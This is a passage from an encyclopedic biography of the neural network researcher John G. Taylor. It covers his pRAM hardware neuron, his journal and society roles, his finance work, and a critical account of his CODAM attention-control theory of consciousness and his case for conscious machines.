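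Clarkson reported that one module could update all 128 units at least every 50 microseconds, while the 1992 paper gives 100 microseconds for a new set of outputs. Both note that biological neurons respond more slowly. Inputs between 0 and 1 take longer. The design in the first patent averages them over 256 steps if the memory has 8 bits, which takes about 13 milliseconds at 50 microseconds a step.

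The chip worked on small problems. *The pRAM* (Clarkson, Ng and Guan, 1993) described a third-generation version that learned by reinforcement without an outside computer, and reported tests of a small network on pattern recognition. *Stand-alone hardware-based learning system* (Clarkson and Ng, 1995) described using a later chip, the pRAM-256, to balance an upright pendulum on a moving cart, a common test for control systems. *A pulse-based reinforcement algorithm for learning continuous functions* (Gorse, Romano-Critchley and Taylor, 1997) described a method that lengthened the pulse trains during training. Longer trains give a less noisy average, so the network could explore widely at first and settle later.

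The clearest performance figure comes from *Speaker identification for security systems using reinforcement-trained pRAM neural network architectures* (2001), which reports that pRAM networks identified about 97% of speakers correctly and that other methods did about as well. This result shows that the pRAM is a workable design but gives little reason to prefer it, except where its simple digital circuits are an advantage.

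Few researchers outside Taylor's circle adopted it. Gurney, who studied related devices at Brunel University, wrote that the field had traditionally seen memory-based neurons as a radical alternative to weighted sums, which had placed them "somewhat outside the mainstream". Weighted-sum units had a practical advantage, since one with a thousand inputs needs only about a thousand weights.

### The Centre for Neural Networks, the societies and the journals

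In 1990 Taylor founded the Centre for Neural Networks at King's, which he directed until his death. Guido Bugmann worked there as his research assistant in 1992–93, and Bart Krekelberg was his doctoral student from 1993 to 1997. Taylor worked on conventional networks as well as the pRAM. In 1999, for instance, he and two colleagues published an analysis of why networks with several layers can temporarily stop improving during training.

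Taylor was president of the European Neural Network Society in 1993–94 and of the International Neural Network Society in 1995. These societies bring together engineers, physicists, psychologists and neuroscientists, mainly through conferences, and he had worked in more of those fields than most members. The presidencies were short, but he was European editor-in-chief of *Neural Networks*, the international society's official journal, from 1990 until he died. This post probably gave him more lasting influence than either presidency, because an editor-in-chief oversees peer review and decides which papers to publish. The journal also published five of his ten papers at the top of Academic Tree's list. Editors often publish in their own journals, and a colleague can handle the reviews, but those papers are slightly weaker evidence of what the rest of the field thought of his work.

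Between 1989 and 1993 he edited or coedited at least five books on neural networks, according to *Taylor, John (Gerald)*, and wrote another, *The Promise of Neural Networks*. In 2009 he became the first chair of the advisory editorial board of *Cognitive Computation*, a new journal on computing inspired by the brain. After his death, the journal devoted a special issue to him, with Cutsuridis and Hussain as guest editors.

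### Brain images and financial markets

After retiring from his chair in 1996, Taylor spent two years as a guest scientist at the research centre in Jülich, Germany, analysing brain images. Scanners show which regions become active during a task, but not how signals pass between them. A modeller can propose a network of connected regions and check whether it would produce the observed activity, though several networks may fit the same images. Taylor and a group led by Krause combined imaging and modelling in this way to study episodic memory, which stores past events, and working memory, which briefly holds attended information ready for report and use. Working memory later became central to his theory of consciousness.

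Taylor also applied neural networks to finance. Cutsuridis and Hussain write that until his death he directed research on global bonds and tactical asset allocation for an investment company. Tactical asset allocation means moving money between types of investment according to short-term forecasts. According to dblp's contents list for the 2002 book *Neural Networks and the Financial Markets*, he and Neep Hazarika wrote a chapter on predicting bonds with a "relevance vector machine", a statistical method that tries many possible predictors and discards most of them. They wrote another on combining forecasts from different models, which helps when the models make different mistakes. Taylor was the sole author of a chapter on multi-agent modelling, in which a computer simulates many interacting traders.

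His work for Commerzbank is harder to confirm. DNA India's *Commerzbank tries to ape the brain to earn more returns* reported that the German bank was developing a neural network with academics at British universities to help it choose among hedge funds and to give early warning of trouble, such as a manager investing outside his brief. Some biographical accounts say that Taylor led the programme from 2007, but the article names none of the academics. Mehraj Mattoo, who ran the bank's hedge fund business, argued that ordinary models rely too much on history. But a neural network also learns from past data, so it can fail in the same way when markets change.

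Mattoo later became managing partner of Commonwealth Capital Management, which used artificial intelligence to select funds. Hedgeweek reported that Deutsche Bank had added the firm's strategy to its dbSelect investment platform. The listing gave the firm a distributor, but without published returns it doesn't show that the models were profitable.

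## Consciousness as attention control, and the case for conscious machines

Taylor had worked on a theory of consciousness since the early 1970s, when, as he remembered it, psychologists opposed even trying to model it. In his first theory, the relational mind, an input becomes conscious when it evokes related memories, which give it content and meaning. He presented an updated version in *The Race for Consciousness* (1999), which compared the competing theories to horses in a race. The winning post stood for the ingredient in brain activity that "sparks consciousness into life". He accepted that nobody could prove scientifically that a system built to his design had an inner life, and hoped at most to show that one should expect it to have one.

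Reviews were mixed. Broderick, in *The Race for Consciousness*, a 2002 review that shares the book's title, praised its detailed tour of neuroscience but saw no sign that anyone was near a finish line. Thomas (2001), in *Review of John Taylor, The Race for Consciousness*, wrote that the book tried to survey the field and to make Taylor's theory the favourite, and that "neither aim is very well realized". (MIT Press's page for one of the chapters, *The Emergence of Self* (1999), calls Taylor "a prominent debunker of pseudoscience", which is a fair description of him only after 1978.)

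Broderick also objected that finding the brain events sufficient for consciousness, as Taylor was trying to do, would not solve the philosopher David Chalmers's "hard problem" of why any brain events come with experience at all. This objection applies equally to Taylor's later work.

The relational theory explained more about what people experience than about who experiences it. To fill this gap, Taylor (1995), in *We have the technology*, had proposed a brain module that compares activity from a person's own memories and goals with activity from outside. He suggested that when people look inward for the self, the module has only its own activity to compare. He likened it to a football referee who keeps track only of himself and lets the match fall into disorder. From about 2000 he developed a different answer, based on attention.

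### How CODAM works

Attention is the process by which the brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others. CODAM, short for Corollary Discharge of Attention Movement, models attention as a control system of the kind engineers design. Taylor (2007) describes the parts of this system in *CODAM*.

Suppose a woman is looking for her keys on a cluttered desk. Her prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, holds the goal of finding them. The goal biases a controller, probably in the parietal lobe, which works backwards from the wanted result to the command that would produce it. The command goes to the visual areas, where it amplifies the response to the keys relative to the response to the pens and papers. The amplified activity then has to reach working memory. When it does, she sees the keys and can say where they are.

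A system with only these parts cannot quickly correct a command after sending it. Taylor therefore added a corollary discharge, a copy of the controller's command. Biologists had proposed in 1950 that the brain copies the commands it sends to the eye muscles, and engineers use similar copies to make control systems faster and more accurate. In CODAM, the copy goes to a separate buffer and arrives while the activity from the keys is still on its way to working memory. It helps that activity enter working memory and holds back activity from everything else on the desk.

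The copy also lets the brain predict what attention is about to deliver, so a monitor can check early whether the prediction matches the goal. If the woman's phone lights up and draws her attention, the prediction no longer matches the goal of finding keys. The monitor then sends an error signal to the controller, which moves her attention back. Taylor thought this speed and accuracy helped animals survive, since a slower system would leave them vulnerable to fast predators.

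Taylor found some support in a 2006 experiment by Hickey, McDonald and Theeuwes. People searched for an item with an odd shape while another item with an odd colour distracted them. A brain signal called the N2pc, which is stronger on the side of the brain opposite the attended item, appeared first for the coloured distractor and then for the target. Taylor took this as a monitor correcting a mistake. The experiment does show attention going to the distractor and then to the target, but the brain could have corrected the mistake after processing the distractor in the ordinary way, without using a copy of the attention signal.

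### The owner and the content

Taylor divided consciousness into content, such as the look of the keys, and an owner who experiences it. The owner is the pre-reflective self, the sense of being the one who has an experience, before any thought about oneself. Phenomenologists, who study experience from the inside, had long argued for something like this. Taylor identified the owner with the attention copy in its buffer, and the content with the later activity in working memory, together with the activity in visual areas that supplies the detail. By his timing, the owner appears about 180 to 250 milliseconds after the keys come into view, and the content about 100 milliseconds later.

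One reason for the match is that a command to move attention contains no colours, shapes or sounds, and the pre-reflective self is supposed to have no content either. Taylor also appealed to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker's 1968 point that if a man says he is in pain, it makes no sense to ask whether he is sure that he is the one in pain. Taylor thought CODAM explained this immunity to error, because the copy admits to working memory only what the controller has selected. But this filter prevents mistakes about which object was selected, and Shoemaker was writing about mistakes over who is having the experience. Even if a woman's brain selects the keys perfectly, that doesn't explain why the experience of them is hers.

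Taylor found further support in meditation. Some experienced meditators report "pure consciousness", in which they are awake but aware of nothing in particular. He suggested that they have learned to direct attention at its own movement and to shut out the senses, so that the owner, normally present for a fraction of a second, lasts for minutes or hours. Brain imaging has found more activity in the frontal lobes and less in the visual areas during meditation. This fits his account, but it would also fit any theory in which meditators concentrate hard and ignore what they see. Taylor hoped the explanation might help reconcile science and religion, since many people regard the state as the basis of religious experience. He did not think the state was useful for much else, and quoted the Zen monk Hakuin's description of its practitioners as "sitting like bumps on a log, nodding off".

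Taylor used the same two-step sequence to explain personal memory. In *On the neurodynamics of the creation of consciousness* (2007), he proposed that the hippocampus, which stores memories of events, records the owner signal first and then the content. Recalling the event then brings back the owner signal too, so the woman remembers finding the keys as something that happened to her.

### The attentional blink

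Taylor's main evidence came from the attentional blink. In a typical experiment, a person watches digits flash on a screen at about ten a second and has to report two letters hidden among them. People often miss the second letter if it comes about 300 milliseconds after the first. They do better when the gap is shorter or longer, so a graph of their accuracy against the gap is U-shaped.

Electrodes on the scalp record a series of voltage waves after each item, including a negative wave called the N2 and a later positive one called the P3. Taylor took at least part of the N2 as a sign of the attention copy, and the P3 as a sign that the item had reached working memory. A letter that someone misses during the blink produces no P3, and in at least one experiment it produced no N2 either.

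Fragopanagos, Kockelkoren and Taylor simulated the blink in 2005. In their simulation, the first target inhibits the controller while entering working memory, which protects that target from interruption. If the second target arrives during this period, it gets a weak attention signal and a weak copy. It fails to reach working memory because the copy is too weak to help.

That year Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene published recordings sorted by whether people saw the second target. When people saw it, the P3 of the first target was smaller. Taylor concluded that the copy for the second target had suppressed the first target in working memory. He also took a reduced N2 for the second target as evidence of inhibition in the other direction. In *Resolving some confusions over attention and consciousness* (2007), Taylor and Fragopanagos ran the simulation with inhibition from the copy at strengths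 of 0, 0.5 and 1. At full strength, the first target's activity in working memory fell by about 10%.

The simulation shows that an attention copy could produce the result. It is weaker evidence that the copy exists, because the two men added the new connection after the recordings came out, although Taylor said the 2005 paper had already proposed it. A simpler explanation is that both targets draw on the same limited capacity. The second would then be detected more often when the first uses less of it, and the first target's P3 would be smaller on those trials even if the brain makes no copy.

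The N2 is also an uncertain marker. Taylor wrote in 2007 that he did not know how much of it came from attention, and that only the N2pc clearly tracked where attention was going. One study found no N2pc when the blink was at its deepest, yet people still detected some of the second targets. Another study used magnetic recordings and found activity in the parietal lobe at about 180 to 200 milliseconds and in the temporal lobe at 220 to 240. Taylor interpreted the earlier activity as the controller issuing its command and the later activity as the copy arriving. But the temporal lobe also helps to recognise objects, so the later activity might be the effect of the command rather than the copy.

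In his last book, Taylor conceded that CODAM's basic problem over the previous decade had been the lack of clear experimental evidence for the attention copy. He called the Sergent recordings only a first sighting, which needed more data. The gap was serious because without the copy, CODAM includes no owner of experience and is much like other models of attention.

### Can attention and consciousness come apart?

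Taylor held that nothing becomes conscious without attention. In the 2000s several neuroscientists, including Christof Koch and Victor Lamme, argued that attention and consciousness are separate processes. Some of their evidence concerned attention without consciousness, which Taylor could accept. The patient GY had blindsight. After brain damage, he could respond to objects in a part of his visual field where he said he could not see them. An arrow, correct on 80% of trials, pointed to the side where a bar would appear, and GY identified the bar's orientation better than chance. His attention had reached the bar, but he was not aware of it. Taylor and Fragopanagos replied that attention is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient, because the copy and the amplified input must both reach their buffers.

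That reply creates another difficulty. In masking experiments, people fail to see a briefly shown object because four dots around it stay on the screen after it has gone. The unseen object still produces an N2. The CODAM simulation reproduced this, with a nearly normal copy for the object but too little activity in working memory for anyone to report it. But if the copy is the owner of experience, the person should have a moment of owning nothing, like a very short version of pure consciousness. Nobody seems to report this. Taylor listed among his open questions what people experience when they have an N2 but no P3.

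Evidence of consciousness without attention was more threatening to Taylor's theory. Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya pointed to experiments in which people concentrated on letters in the centre of a screen and could still tell whether a picture at the edge contained an animal. Taylor and Fragopanagos objected that the subjects had trained for up to ten hours, so their answers might have become automatic, or they might have learned to attend to two places at once. They proposed scanning subjects' brains during the task to look for the circuits that automatic responses use. The test was reasonable, but they had no such scans, so they had shown only that Koch and Tsuchiya's conclusion did not necessarily follow.

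Lamme relied partly on change blindness, the failure to notice large changes in a scene. In the experiment that Taylor and Fragopanagos simulated, eight bars appear in a circle for half a second. A grey screen replaces them for 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, and then they return, sometimes with one turned. People detect the change almost perfectly if a cue marks the bar that may change during the first display. They score about 90% if the cue comes during the grey screen and 60% if it comes when the bars return. Working memory holds only about four items, so the 90% score suggests people briefly retain more. Lamme thought they were briefly conscious of all the bars and needed attention only to report one.

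Taylor and Fragopanagos answered that attention had covered the whole circle from the start and left weak traces of every bar, which the cue could strengthen before they faded. In their simulation, the trace of the cued bar fell steadily from 4 units with an early cue to the background level of 0.9 with the latest cues. This broadly matched the experiments. But Lamme's account also includes a rich store that fades, so the simulation gives no reason to prefer thinly spread attention to consciousness without attention.

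### Does a control signal have to be felt?

Even if the brain makes an attention copy, the copy might work without anyone feeling anything. In *Assessing Artificial Consciousness*, Aleksander, Awret and colleagues (2008) reviewed a chapter in which Taylor described CODAM, and asked why anticipating an input correctly should make it feel like one's own. People also experience surprises as their own. CODAM partly answers this, since a sudden noise still has to capture the controller, which then issues a command and a copy. That explains why a surprise would have an owner signal, but not why the signal should feel like ownership, which was the reviewers' question. Taylor traced the idea of a copy to the control of eye movements, so being a copy cannot be enough to produce that feeling.

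Taylor replied that consciousness has a function. He argued that the attention copy speeds up access to working memory and reduces errors, and he saw no reason why such a standard engineering technique would not have evolved. This is a good argument that an attention copy is useful, but it doesn't explain the feeling, because an unfelt copy would be just as fast and accurate. In 2002 he had made a stronger claim, that the pre-reflective self is the copy itself rather than something the copy produces. Such an identity needs no mechanism to connect its two sides, but it does require strong evidence that they always occur together, which he did not have.

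He also had to deal with evidence that consciousness comes too late to do anything. The physiologist Benjamin Libet found that brain activity preparing a spontaneous movement starts about 550 milliseconds before it, while people become aware of deciding to move only about 200 milliseconds before. Taylor pointed out that awareness of a visual stimulus takes about as long to develop. He traced the movement to a goal that the experimenter's instructions had set earlier, so in his view consciousness was part of carrying out a task already under way. This makes the delay somewhat less mysterious but does not show that awareness helps to start the movement, and Taylor admitted that the case still needed work.

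### Conscious machines

Taylor had argued for conscious machines well before CODAM. His 1995 article responded to an argument against machine minds that the philosopher John Lucas and the mathematician Roger Penrose had based on Gödel's theorem. Any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains a true statement that it cannot prove. They argued that people can see that the statement is true, so their minds cannot be machines. Taylor answered that much creative thinking is unconscious trial and error, which need not rest on consistent beliefs, and that a machine could also have conscious and unconscious levels. When a reader objected, Taylor (1995), in *Neural path is a grey matter*, replied that neural models of subliminal perception were already beginning to separate the two levels. He thought that neural networks were sufficient for human creativity and said that this claim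 was testable.

The article also described PSYCHE, a project by teams in five European countries to simulate the whole brain's activity on a large parallel computer. Taylor wrote that a model of the mind describes experience without containing it, just as a model of an electron is not an electron. But he added that PSYCHE might become self-conscious, especially if it were built in hardware. In his clearest public remark on the ethics of conscious machines, he asked whether it would then have legal rights, a question he left for the next century.

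CODAM gave him a more definite design. In "Through Machine Attention to Machine Consciousness", the 2007 chapter that Aleksander and colleagues reviewed, he argued that a conscious robot would need control of its attention, states that represent the world, and a pre-reflective self, without which those representations would mean nothing to it. The robot would have goals, a controller, a model that predicts the results of its commands, a working memory for its senses and a separate buffer for the attention copy.

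The parts do not have to resemble brain tissue. Taylor noted that crows reason about as well as chimpanzees although their brains have a very different structure, and he hoped that people could build his model in several ways. But according to the reviewers, he argued briefly that CODAM would produce consciousness only in hardware, not in software. His argument resembles the philosopher John Searle's claim that a program can simulate a mind without being one. Gamez (2008), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, makes the same point by noting that a computer can model the price of gold without containing any gold.

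The reviewers thought the hardware argument was too short to persuade anyone. The line between hardware and software is also hard to draw, since the pRAM chip, with its "virtual" neurons, could fall on either side. A program can also provide speed and error correction, the functions Taylor attributed to consciousness.

The reviewers also complained that Taylor had not shown why a complex thermostat could not implement CODAM. An ordinary thermostat has a goal and corrects errors, but it has only one input, so it has nothing to attend to. A small robot with a camera would be a better example, because an engineer could give it all the parts on Taylor's list without making it very clever. Taylor would then have to accept that the robot was conscious or say what was missing. Gamez distinguishes machines with an architecture linked to human consciousness from machines that really have experiences.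 Taylor's simulations belong to the first group, and he gave no convincing reason to think that a robot built on the same plan would belong to the second.

The chapter ended with the practical problems in building such a robot. Taylor's other papers of that year show that much of the theory was also unfinished. He wanted to extend CODAM to reasoning and planning. He thought that competition between the senses for a single controller might produce a unified self, but said the idea needed much more investigation. The reviewers still called the model "a very good place to start".

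### Last work and later theories

Taylor kept developing the theory until he died. Conscious Robots' *First Issue of the IJMC* lists his article "Beyond Consciousness?" in the first issue of the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, in June 2009. In 2011 he applied CODAM to schizophrenia, in which some patients lose the sense that their thoughts are their own. He tried to explain the main groups of symptoms by disturbances in the attention system and in two of the brain's chemical messengers, dopamine and acetylcholine.

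Taylor died in March 2012, and his book on CODAM, whose title ends with a question mark, came out the following year. In its first chapter, *The story of consciousness*, he returned to the subject that had made him famous, comparing the hidden centre of the self to a black hole.

The psychologist Michael Graziano has since developed a theory that also starts from the control of attention. In *Consciousness Engineered*, Graziano (2016) argues that a brain controls its attention better if it has a simplified model of what attention is and what it is doing, which he calls an attention schema. He imagines a robot looking at an apple. With a model of the apple and a model of itself, the robot can describe both but cannot say how they are related. Once it also has a rough model of its own attention, it will report that its mind has taken hold of the apple in some nonphysical way, because the model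 leaves out the mechanism of attention.

The attention copy in CODAM is a brief command with no content, and Taylor took it to be a real feeling of ownership. Graziano's schema is a lasting description, full of content and partly wrong, which he uses to explain why people insist that they have experiences. Because his theory has to explain only this insistence, it has less trouble with the objection that a control signal need not be felt. But many people will think he has left out the experience itself, which Taylor was trying to explain.

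If awareness is the brain's model of its attention, as Graziano proposes, people like GY should still be able to attend to something they are unaware of, but their attention should be less stable and easier to disturb. Taylor also accepted that attention can occur without awareness, but he attributed this to the attended stimulus failing to reach working memory.

Some consciousness researchers still use control theory. Heile (2026), in *The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness*, places experience in a part of the brain's control system that checks its model of the world for inconsistencies and can signal that attention is needed when it finds one. The theory holds that people are conscious of the whole visual field, including the parts outside their focused attention. Heile proposes testing one version of the theory by looking for checks on those parts when the eyes move.
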